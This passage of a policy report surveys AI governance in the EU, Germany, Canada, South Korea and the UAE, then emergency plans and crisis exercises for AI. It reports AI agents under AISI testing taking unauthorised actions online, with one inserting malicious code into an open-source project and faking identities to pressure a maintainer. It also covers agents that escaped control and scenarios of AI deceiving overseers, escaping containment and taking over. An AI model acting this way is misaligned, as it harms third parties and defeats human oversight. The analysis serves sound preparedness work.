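Legal powers have not yet given the EU earlier access to models either. *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026) reported in September that access had taken three months. Under a voluntary agreement, AISI had tested Anthropic's June models before their release.

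### What fixed dates are worth

The negotiators who chose August 2026 could not have known that two companies would admit losing control of their agents days before that date. Their schedule worked because it did not depend on a forecast. The new powers would begin unless legislators stopped them, so nobody in Brussels had to persuade others that summer that the threat justified them. Ministers in London were still arguing over that question in November. A date in law also gave companies two years to prepare and gave the Commission a reason to hire, even if it hired slowly.

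Under the same calendar, the Office still had no enforcement powers in spring 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model first alarmed governments. Asked whether the EU could enforce its rules on such models, Virkkunen replied that information requests and access "will become mandatory" in August. The year between the start of the duties and the start of enforcement would have mattered little if AI had progressed slowly, but AI's hacking ability advanced sharply during that year.

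The dates are also less firm than they look. The EU took more than three years to pass the Act, but only about eight months to propose and complete the omnibus that delayed part of it. Later legislators can likewise delay any deadline that becomes expensive to meet.

The Act has several ways to keep up with the technology between changes in the law. One is a decision point, which is a date or measured threshold, set in advance, at which a plan must be reviewed or changed. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it, a tenth of the figure in the draft Great American AI Act. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks and comes under the stricter duties, whether the model crosses the threshold in 2026 or 2040. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and as training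 becomes more efficient, equally dangerous models will need fewer operations.

The Commission can correct for this by placing a less heavily trained model under the stricter duties, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule it makes under authority the legislators have already given it. Parliament or the member states have three months to object, which they can extend to six. The Commission can also use delegated acts to add high-risk uses.

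Codes of practice add detail that would soon be outdated in a statute. Independent experts drafted the first code for general-purpose models with advice from companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It spells out how a developer can meet the Act's broad duties, for example by setting risk levels in advance and deciding what to do when a model reaches them. The code can be updated without a vote in Parliament, but the first version was still late. The Act called for it by May 2025, and companies got it about three weeks before their duties began. The code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, and the Commission then has to judge its methods case by case, which is hard for a safety unit of about 40 people.

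Delegated acts and codes can change who falls under the Act's duties and explain how to meet them, but they cannot remove the exemption for testing before release. If the Court of Justice reads that exemption broadly, only a new law could narrow it. The omnibus took eight months even though it mostly gave companies more time, and they would probably fight much harder against an amendment that let the AI Office inspect models they are still testing.

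## New institutes and ministers in Germany, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

Governments outside the United States and China have little direct power over most frontier developers, but they can learn to evaluate new models themselves, decide who takes charge when a model alarms their banks or cyber defenders, and set rules for companies that sell in their markets. Germany has chosen a technical institute, Canada and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) rely mainly on a minister, and South Korea combines a law, a presidential committee and a deputy prime minister.

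### Germany: an institute made from two agencies

Germany's National Security Council, where Chancellor Friedrich Merz meets ministers and representatives of the security agencies, decided on June 8, 2026 to create an AI Safety and Security Institute. The institute is meant to pool the state's capacity to analyse the capabilities and risks of modern AI models, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The decision came more than two years after Germany promised to support such institutes at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, as Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*. Wider public interest came only with a debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's Mythos against the German financial system, according to Wählisch (2026) in *What Germany's AI Security Institute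 Could Learn From Other Countries*.

Pralle and colleagues argue that Germany needs its own institute even though the EU already has the AI Office, because national security remains the job of each member state. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market rather than by any one country's exposure. Until Germany can test models itself, it also depends on what foreign institutes are willing to share.

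The government is building the institute in stages. In the first stage it is "virtual", made up of people and equipment at two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles cybersecurity and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) covers safety more broadly, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). This core was working by early August. The institute opened in Berlin on August 31 without a photo call or ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

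That was twelve weeks after the council's decision, about half the time Britain took to go from a taskforce to an institute. Germany was faster because it borrowed existing staff.

In the second stage, which has no announced date, the institute is supposed to cover more subjects and have more capacity. The launch announcement gave no budget or number of posts, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). In July the government told parliament that it could not yet describe the institute's long-term legal structure. By October 27 it still had no concrete plans for the organisation, staffing or funding of the expansion, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

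Germany started small, which let it begin work before settling several arguments, including one about where the institute should be. Saarland offered to cover the rent for a time if the institute came to Saarbrücken, Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and individual members of parliament wanted Dresden or Darmstadt. The first stage went to Berlin because it is close to the ministries, but the location of the second is still undecided. A second stage without a date or a budget can slip for years without anyone deciding to delay it, which is the weakness of this approach.

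No law established the institute, and it has no regulatory powers. The digital and interior ministries share responsibility for it. So far the government has set up a working core and held technical exchanges with France, Britain and the AI Office.

### Pay, access and duplication in Germany

Germany can't easily copy AISI's pay allowance because a rule called the *Besserstellungsverbot* stops federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45% since 2023, according to figures from the payroll company Rise that Pralle and colleagues cite.

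They suggest setting up the institute as a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government, modelled on SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk innovation. SPRIND can decide to pay staff above the usual scales when it has compelling reasons. It can also manage 30% of its annual funding on its own account, which lets it carry money into later years and move it between projects. SPRIND has these freedoms because of a 2023 statute, not because it is a company, so the institute would need a similar law to have them.

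In *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom proposes doing this in two steps. A cabinet decision would found the company quickly, and a law would follow to allow higher pay and, later, access to classified material. This would shorten the lead time, but the institute would have to recruit its technical director and founding team before it could offer higher pay. Bitkom itself argues that these people determine who else will join.

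Bitkom also asks for at least €100 million over the first two years and €75 million a year after that, roughly AISI's 2025 budget. Other German proposals start at €60 million. Under Bitkom's plan, the government would release the money in stages as the institute hired first-rate researchers.

Access to unreleased models may be harder to get than money. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* noted that in June there was no official word that any EU body had secured such access from Anthropic or OpenAI. Bitkom believes that companies open their models to AISI because they benefit from its competence. A new institute has no reputation for competence yet. It needs good researchers to earn one, but good researchers want to work where they have access to the models.

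The choice of parent agencies adds to the difficulty. In July the network agency became Germany's central coordinator for the AI Act and the supervisor of products that previously had no regulator, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026). If a developer confidentially showed the institute a model with a serious flaw, the network agency could use what it learned to ask the European Commission to act against the developer. Pralle and colleagues would prevent this by letting the institute pass on only general findings that don't identify a company. That is hard to arrange while the agency's staff do half of the institute's work.

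Grimm's *Getting frontier access* proposes a more ambitious role for AI institutes, as the channel through which European governments obtain the best American models for cyber defence and the military. Grimm argues that officials often use outdated systems and so underestimate what newer ones can do. The arrangement would give companies a commercial reason to cooperate, but the institute would then be testing the products of a supplier its own government relied on. Wählisch sees a milder form of this problem in every voluntary arrangement, because an institute that criticises a company too strongly may lose access to its next model.

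Critics also worry about duplication. According to CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, Kevin Baum, who helped write an earlier proposal for a German institute, warned against simply building another centre and adding to fragmentation. He wanted a "roof with interfaces" to the agencies, researchers and companies already working on the subject. Wählisch fears overlapping research, competing assessments and confusion about who must respond to a serious finding. The BSI already deals with cyber risks, the AI Office can evaluate the same frontier models, and AISI has been testing them for three years.

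For now, using BSI and network agency staff limits the overlap. France similarly brought four existing organisations together in a national institute without creating a new legal entity. A separate German company with its own researchers would overlap more, but it would win developers' trust more easily. Germany will probably have to accept some duplication to gain access. Some of that duplication is useful because a second team can find flaws the first missed, as AISI's testing of American models suggests.

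A more serious problem is that it remains unclear who must respond if the institute finds a dangerous capability. Wählisch asks which authority could demand a correction, when the BSI, the network agency or the AI Office would have to step in, and when the public would hear about it. Ministers could settle this without a law or a large budget by writing down who calls whom. June's events in Washington showed how much time officials lose without such a procedure.

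The institute will need strict rules for its own tests as well. In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Wählisch recounts that one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. AISI found the problem itself and published an account. Secure testing facilities and round-the-clock monitoring take time to set up, and borrowing staff from other agencies does little to shorten that time.

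### Canada: a minister without a department

Prime Minister Mark Carney made Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, Canada's first AI minister in May 2025. The appointment took a day, needed no new law and created no new department. In the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Solomon's title covers AI, digital innovation and the federal development agency for southern Ontario, which supports local businesses and is the only organisation in the title.

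Most officials who work on AI policy belong to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry is the national strategy's formal publisher, although Solomon wrote the foreword. Solomon can therefore set priorities and argue for them in cabinet, but he depends on a department that also answers to another minister.

Justin Trudeau's government launched Canada's safety institute in November 2024, before the ministerial post existed. The OECD places the institute inside ISED. Its main activities are evaluating advanced models, developing test methods and working with institutes abroad. It shares the acronym CAISI with the American centre.

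The institute started with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). That is C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's budget in 2025. The Logic reported that C$27 million of the total goes to CIFAR, a research organisation that funds projects across the country and helps Canada's three national AI institutes hire scientists. The remaining C$23 million is about C$4.6 million a year. That would pay for about nine technical employees and no computing power, at the Institute for Progress's estimate of what such an employee costs in Washington. Canadian salaries are lower, but the testing team would still be very small.

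The division of money makes sense for a country with some of the world's best-known AI researchers. Its universities can spend many years studying how to make AI safe without seeing a company's newest model. In July 2025 Canada joined Britain in funding research on alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human values (Government of Canada, 2025). According to the Government of Canada's parliamentary briefing *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the institute has also taken part in joint testing with foreign counterparts and begun work on all its research priorities for 2025–26. The institute is less well suited to telling a minister within days whether a new model is dangerous.

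Solomon's main product is the national strategy, "AI for All", which Carney launched on June 4, 2026, almost 13 months after the appointment. The government had received more than 11,000 submissions and set up a task force of 28 experts. The strategy covers ten years and includes more than C$2 billion of spending, some of it already announced, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). Its targets include:

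- raising the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034
- creating up to 250,000 jobs through the adoption of AI by 2031
- building a world-leading supercomputer by 2031

These targets fit a future in which AI spreads gradually through the economy. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, AI will overtake the best human researchers about seven years before Canada is due to reach its target for business adoption. The strategy acknowledges that technology may move at "staggering speeds" and promises to adapt, but none of its headline targets depends on what AI can do by then. A decision point would help, such as a commitment to review the jobs target once AI can do most office work unaided. CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) described the document as light on timelines and details.

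The strategy's largest gap is that it contains no plan for an AI-specific law. Trudeau's government had proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Solomon thought the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation. The strategy relies instead on promised privacy and online safety bills and a voluntary certificate for trustworthy AI.

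Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, accepts Canada's decision not to copy the EU's AI Act but criticises the plans that remain. In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, Geist (2026) argues that Canada will never outspend the market and that its government can contribute most by providing a clear legal framework. He wanted a transparency law requiring companies to disclose where they use AI and which works they used to train their models. Privacy and online safety bills, plus more money for the safety institute, would not address problems such as automated hiring and police use of AI.

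Geist also gives an example of how little one minister can control. On the day the government promised stronger privacy protection in the AI strategy, it was pressing ahead in Parliament with a separate bill to make companies retain metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. A government can reasonably want both privacy and better tools for the police, but someone has to settle the conflict between them, and an AI minister who relies on another minister's department is poorly placed to do it.

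### South Korea: a committee, a deputy prime minister and a law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. The National Assembly had been considering AI bills since 2020 and passed this one almost unanimously in December 2024, during a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law three weeks before the vote, and the Assembly had since impeached and suspended him. The law took effect under his successor, Lee Jae-myung, of the opposing party.

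South Korea divides authority over AI among three levels. President Lee chairs the National AI Strategy Committee, where ministers sit with people from companies and universities. The committee sets the overall direction of AI policy and can settle disputes between ministries. Yoon created its predecessor by decree in 2024. Lee relaunched it under a new name in September 2025, and the Act now gives the committee a basis in law.

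The Minister of Science and ICT runs AI policy day to day. In October 2025 the Lee government raised the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, who previously led AI research at the electronics group LG, to the rank of deputy prime minister. The rank lets Bae convene other ministers and coordinate their work on science and AI, but not dismiss them or take their budgets. Under the Act, the science ministry drafts a national AI plan every three years and the committee approves it.

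The ministry also enforces the Act. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and label some of what it produces. Those that offer "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage the risks and provide for human oversight. Developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so the duty currently covers very few models.

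South Korea's science ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. The fine for ignoring such an order is at most 30 million won, about $20,000. That might matter to a start-up but is negligible for OpenAI or Google, which would probably comply more to keep good relations with a large market.

Even these fines are on hold until at least late January 2027, because the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year when the Act took effect. Companies' duties have applied since January 2026, but during the grace period the ministry advises companies on how to comply and investigates only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of people's rights.

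The EU fixed its enforcement date in law, but South Korea left the grace period to ministry policy and set only a minimum length of one year. The ministry could extend it if small companies were still struggling, or end it after the year if AI advanced quickly. However, the end of the grace period is a weak decision point because officials can move it by themselves, and companies can lobby for an extension without having to persuade the National Assembly.

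Most of the government's AI spending goes to building an industry. President Lee asked the Assembly for 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, about $7 billion and roughly three times the previous year's figure. About 7.5 trillion of that was for training people and infrastructure. The country's AI safety institute is tiny by comparison. It opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute, with plans for about 30 staff. The Act allows the science minister to operate such an institute, which gives it a firmer legal basis than AISI has but does not guarantee its budget.

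In South Korea, the same ministry promotes the AI industry, spends much of the AI budget and regulates AI companies. The European AI Office also combines these tasks, but the safety duties it enforces carry heavier penalties. South Korea delivered its broad AI law on schedule but has not yet shown that it will use the law against a large company.

### The United Arab Emirates: a minister beside much richer institutions

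In October 2017, the UAE appointed the world's first AI minister, 27-year-old Omar Al Olama, as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. His title later expanded to include the digital economy and remote work. A minister of state in the UAE sits in the federal cabinet but does not run a full ministry. The AI minister holds the post by cabinet appointment, reports to the Prime Minister and has a small office, whose staff and budget are hard to establish from outside.

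Al Olama's work has consisted mainly of planning, persuading and training. The cabinet adopted a national AI strategy for 2031, and his office set up courses for officials and brought federal and local bodies together in an AI council. In 2024 it issued a non-binding charter of principles for developing and using AI. His appointment also drew a lot of attention abroad and gave companies and foreign governments a contact for AI, five years before ChatGPT led most other countries to think about having one.

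Other institutions did most of what made the UAE important in AI, and nearly all of them belong to Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates. Its government founded a university for AI in 2019. In 2023 its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon, a family of open-weight models that briefly led a public ranking. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, a technology company partly owned by an Abu Dhabi state investor, after G42 agreed to cut ties with Chinese suppliers. In May 2025 G42 announced a one-gigawatt computing centre with OpenAI and other American companies.

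Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, Abu Dhabi's council for AI and advanced technology, and MGX, an investment company that the emirate set up for AI in 2024. The most important decisions, about which chips to buy and whether to side with American or Chinese suppliers, therefore came from people with money, family authority and control of security policy. A federal minister of state could not have ordered Abu Dhabi to make these investments, since each emirate controls its own oil wealth.

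The minister may still have helped, since early training and publicity could have made officials more willing to use AI and foreign engineers more willing to move to the country. This effect is hard to separate from that of the UAE's investments. Saudi Arabia has pursued similar investments through a state data authority and a state-owned AI company without appointing an AI minister, which suggests the UAE would have built much of its industry without the post.

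Governments that cite the UAE as a model for appointing an AI minister should be careful about what they expect to copy. They can appoint a minister in a day, but they probably do not have a sovereign investor with hundreds of billions of dollars or a ruling family that can settle disputes between ministries in private.

### Speed, authority and survival

| Arrangement | Time to create | Authority over other ministries | Change of government |
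|---|---|---|---|
| German institute | Twelve weeks with borrowed staff; no date for the second stage | None, though it can advise the Chancellor's security council | Not yet tested |
| Canadian AI minister | A day; almost 13 months to a strategy | Little | Not yet tested |
| South Korean committee and deputy prime minister | Months | High while the president takes an interest | Yoon's committee continued under Lee with a new name; the deputy's rank is not yet tested |
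| South Korean AI Basic Act | More than five years from the first bills to taking effect | Names the science ministry as the lead | Passed under one party's president and took effect under another's |
| UAE AI minister | A day | Little, especially over Abu Dhabi | Continued after a new president took over in 2022, but without contested elections |

Every government was able to start quickly, but each start left different gaps. Canada and the UAE appointed a minister at once, then had to wait for the staff, plans and cooperation a minister needs to be effective. Germany had experts working within weeks but still lacks a budget and a permanent structure. In July 2026 Australia announced that it would set up an AI office to coordinate regulation, according to iTnews' *Australia to establish government AI office*. It will face the same choice between borrowing staff and waiting to hire new ones.

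South Korea's committee has the strongest authority over other ministries because the head of government chairs it and a senior minister follows up its decisions, as Diamond and Luthra's argument about British departments would predict. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on the head of government's attention. Germany's security council has a similar advantage because the Chancellor chairs it, but the constitution leaves each minister in charge of their own department. An institute that reports to two ministers could therefore find a serious risk and then have to wait for both to agree on what to do.

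South Korea's experience also shows that a minister's rank can be lost when the government changes. In 2004 President Roh Moo-hyun made the science minister a deputy prime minister. The next president, from the rival party, abolished the rank in 2008, and it did not return until Lee restored it 17 years later. The AI Basic Act, by contrast, has so far survived an impeachment and a change of ruling party. One case can't prove that laws last longer than titles, but this one is consistent with what Lewis found about American agencies.

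The evidence from Canada is weaker. Its safety institute continued when Carney replaced Trudeau, but both are Liberals, and the AI minister has served under only one prime minister. No law protects either the post or the institute. A Conservative government could drop the post on its first day in office, but scrapping the institute would take a little longer because it has a multi-year budget and agreements with researchers.

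If the most capable systems arrive in 2027, Germany's borrowed experts will probably be more useful than a South Korean law with small and suspended fines, because they can examine a new model as soon as a company or another institute gives them access. If those systems arrive around 2040, later governments can build on the South Korean Act, and the National Assembly will have had many chances to raise the penalties. Germany could prepare for both cases by keeping the virtual core running while it passes the law its institute needs for pay and independence. If ministers choose a legal form soon, there is time to do this before the next regular federal election, due by early 2029, after which a different coalition could reconsider the plan.

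## Emergency plans and crisis exercises for AI

Germany has not yet decided who must act if its new institute finds a dangerous capability in a model. Governments can use an emergency plan to settle such questions in advance. The plan needs four parts: a way to detect the threat, a route for passing a warning to someone able to act, legal authority for the action, and a response that people have rehearsed. A gap in one part can make the others useless. Testers who discover a dangerous model achieve little if nobody knows whom to warn, and without legal authority, a minister who receives the warning can only ask the company for help.

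Emergency plans suit governments that do not know which AI timeline to believe, because the response to a stolen model would be much the same in 2027 as in 2040. Officials would still have to keep the technical details and phone numbers current. A small team can write a plan and hold a drill within months, but the powers that the plan relies on may take years to obtain.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first detailed assessments of whether the US government could handle an AI crisis. Its approach comes from fields such as counter-terrorism, where officials also prepare for threats without knowing their form or date. It covers three cases: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign state that steals a powerful model's weights, and a publicly released model that helps people make biological weapons after someone bypasses its safeguards.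 In the second and third cases, nearly all the useful work happens before the theft or release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

### A loss of control, step by step

In the first case, an AI company's existing system has already made its research two to three times faster, and a new system seems to make it ten times faster. Tests suggest the new system is almost able to deceive the scientists overseeing it and can find flaws in the software meant to contain it. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but executives refuse because a less careful rival might overtake them. Within days or months, the system is running research that the staff cannot follow, and the company loses control of it.

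Wasil and colleagues then ask how the government would find out. The company's researchers would know first, and some of them are worried, but they don't know which official to contact. Government testers might spot the danger, but only if the company chose to show them a system it was using internally. In 2024 an executive order from President Biden required developers of the largest models to report the results of safety tests, but it would not have required them to report a dangerous ability that a researcher noticed outside a formal test.

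The warning could also stall inside government. A junior official might not know which agency was responsible, and a senior official might not see why a system that is good at AI research threatens national security when it has not attacked anything.

If the warning does reach the president's advisers, Wasil and colleagues want the government, within 48 hours, to halt further development of the system, secure its weights, and bring AI and national-security experts together. Their later steps are more speculative. They expect the United States would nationalise the most advanced AI development and try to reach an agreement with China.

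They do not name a law that would let an official order the halt, though they accept that such authority may have to exist in advance. The export controls of June 2026 would be a poor substitute because they would not stop a company's American staff from using a system internally.

The scenario ends with an AI takeover, though the paper calls its particular version of the takeover quite unlikely. The scenario's beginning looks more realistic than it did in 2024. METR's rough estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is close to the scenario's starting point, and OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, which was a small loss of control.

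American preparations have changed unevenly since the assessment.

| Part of the plan | 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developers of the largest models had to report to the federal government; testing was voluntary | President Trump has revoked that duty; federal testing is still voluntary; California requires incident reports, and New York will from January |
| Passing on a warning | No office with clear responsibility | A classified process covers models' hacking abilities; experts still want one office to coordinate the rest |
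| Legal authority | No power written for AI emergencies | Still none; a draft bill would create emergency halting orders |
| Rehearsal | A first federal exercise on AI-related cyber incidents, in June | Officials have also played through wider crises with outside researchers |

The Federation of American Scientists reported in *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) that the US government had not yet developed robust contingency plans for future AI systems. The report draws on a meeting of about 80 officials and experts at the US Capitol. The federation suggested a coordinating office modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from many agencies.

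Some of the 2024 recommendations have gained support. Wasil and colleagues proposed that government auditors work inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and the SAFE AI Act would place evaluators there. Others need no legislation. For example, an agency could interview researchers at the leading companies every month, or train the staff of an existing hotline to recognise an AI emergency.

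### RAND's "Infinite Potential" exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of exercises called "Infinite Potential" in which officials and experts respond to imaginary AI crises. By the autumn of 2025 it had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. The centre responsible for the series has now run hundreds of simulations, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

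A session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. They usually act as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they agree on advice for the president. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise again. A notetaker records what they argue about and what they wish they had.

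*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions about a race with China. Players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, and that depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

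Many published forecasts differ because they define terms differently, and the same disagreement would therefore arise during a crisis, with much less time to resolve it. A government could reduce the problem by deciding beforehand which abilities would count as an emergency and who would check a company's claim. CAISI is the obvious body to do the checking, but it would need enough staff to finish within days.

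Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report four sessions about a cyber-attack. In the first turn, an unknown attacker has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators establish that the attack was carried out by AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

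In the first turn, the players struggled mainly because each possible culprit called for a different response. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if the attacker was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks before it spread further. They could hardly do both, but they found some steps that made sense in either case, including isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

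The players also wanted to switch off the most vulnerable machines, but they did not know which machines those were or whether the government could switch them off. Private companies run most of these systems, and foreign manufacturers may have built many of the robots. Some players suggested physical shutdown switches, since an attacker could disable a switch that relied on software. The players concluded that the United States had neither a detailed plan for responding to such an attack nor the means to carry one out.

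A later set of ten sessions, with 119 participants, dealt with an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident. The participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

### Canada's scenarios day

On March 26, 2025, the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a scenarios day in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the results in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026).

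The organisers combined five possible rates of AI progress with two degrees of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers. This gave 30 versions of the world in 2030, from which they chose five:

- AI is barely better than in 2026 but spreads through the economy.
- AI outperforms people at many tasks and might reach AGI at any moment.
- Rival companies or governments each control a superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at most or all mental tasks.
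- One company or government controls the only superintelligence.
- Nobody can control it.

Participants split into groups to discuss the risks in each world and what governments could do about them. In the world where only the United States had superintelligence, several named nuclear confrontation as the main risk, because a rival might strike before the gap in power became too large.

The main conclusion was that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota sorted possible measures into two lists. "No regrets" measures help in most or all scenarios. They include monitoring AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers, improving cyber defences and keeping physical copies of important knowledge in case an emergency forces governments to shut down the internet. "Necessary bets", such as an international agreement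 that could stop anyone from building a superintelligence, matter mainly in one scenario.

A cautious government would carry out the first list and only prepare the second. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it may have to start on both at once, because a measure begun after a sudden advance could arrive too late. Their argument about lead times is sound, but some of the bets conflict. If AI stalls, they want governments to speed up its adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, whereas in the second scenario they want international limits on adoption. A government could draft both policies but not fully carry out both.

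The national AI strategy that Canada published in June 2026 shows little influence from the exercise. Policy Forum Politique (2026), a series on Canadian national security, noted that the strategy did not discuss security or military issues. A contributor to its English edition, Policy Forum (2026), rejected the common objection that Canada need not plan for AGI because it will not build it. Canada has no say over when a foreign company builds such a system, so it needs a plan for the consequences more than a forecast.

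### What exercises can and cannot show

Exercises are a good way to expose gaps in preparation. Players discover that they have no list of vulnerable infrastructure, or that two actions they want to take are incompatible. Officials from different agencies also meet each other before they have to work together. Discovering these problems in an exercise does far less harm than discovering them during a real attack.

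Exercises provide almost no evidence of how likely a crisis is. Players in "Robot Insurgency" asked for secure communications and backup infrastructure because the designers had written a scenario in which AI agents spread through the world's networks. In Ottawa, the organisers deliberately favoured extreme cases, and three of their five scenarios included superintelligence by 2030. The five-year warning came partly from assumptions in a background paper that participants received beforehand. Girven says the purpose of RAND's series is preparedness rather than prediction.

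Real leaders might also behave differently from the players. Only 17 of the 50 people in the four "Robot Insurgency" sessions were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players spent two hours on the problem, without risking their careers or facing an angry public.

RAND's players and the groups in Ottawa had no official plan to test, so neither exercise could show whether such a plan would work. Drills, such as the one that prepared Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for November's cyber-attack, can show this. RAND intends to bring its exercises closer to such drills by giving future players draft plans to criticise and, in some sessions, tools such as a way to identify the attacker quickly. If players with a tool make better decisions than earlier groups did, that would be some evidence that the tool is worth buying.

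### What governments have in place

In February 2026 an MP asked the British government how it coordinated departments' preparations for losing control of an AI system. According to Hansard, Kanishka Narayan replied on March 5 that many experts took the possibility seriously, that AISI was researching it, and that the Alignment Project would distribute up to £27 million for research. He did not mention a plan, a lead department or an exercise.

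Later that month Narayan answered another question, about how AISI received systematic information on AI incidents in critical infrastructure. According to Hansard, the answer referred to AISI's close work with developers. Developers can describe weaknesses that testing has revealed, but a power company or hospital might be the first to see an AI system fail in use. The two answers suggest that research was further advanced than the arrangements for responding, though Britain may have had plans that it kept secret. The incident response capability for AI agents and Burnham's Cabinet committee, both announced later in the year, may narrow that gap.

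China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers that need monitoring and prevention (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

A national standards committee followed in September 2025 with guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and follow the four phases that Chinese law already uses for disasters: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. China can therefore add AI incidents to an existing emergency system in which officials know their roles, which should shorten the lead time considerably.

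But the guidelines are not binding, and Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make every frontier developer commit in advance to specific safety measures if a model becomes dangerously capable. These commitments would give companies a decision point and officials a signal to prepare, but officials would still need a plan for a model that had already escaped or been obtained by people likely to misuse it.

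Few countries seem well prepared. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, compared public information about 24 countries up to the end of August. At most seven (fewer than 30%) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Emergency response and international exercises were also conspicuous gaps. The assessment leaves out military AI and anything governments have not published.

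### What a reporting deadline is worth

Some legislators have started with detection by giving companies a deadline for reporting serious incidents.

| Rules | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; urgent reports can go to the police or another public safety agency |
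| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same |

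The EU's code sets different reporting deadlines for different kinds of harm, which makes sense because a failing power grid needs attention sooner than a violation of someone's rights. The code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have less reason to wait for legal advice before reporting.

All these deadlines run from the time a company knows about an incident, which may be long after it began. In "Robot Insurgency", the agents spread worldwide only a week after the first attack. If the developer had learned on the first day that its model was involved but saw no imminent danger to life, it could legally have waited to tell California until eight days after the situation was out of control. Under New York's deadline, it would have had to report by the third day.

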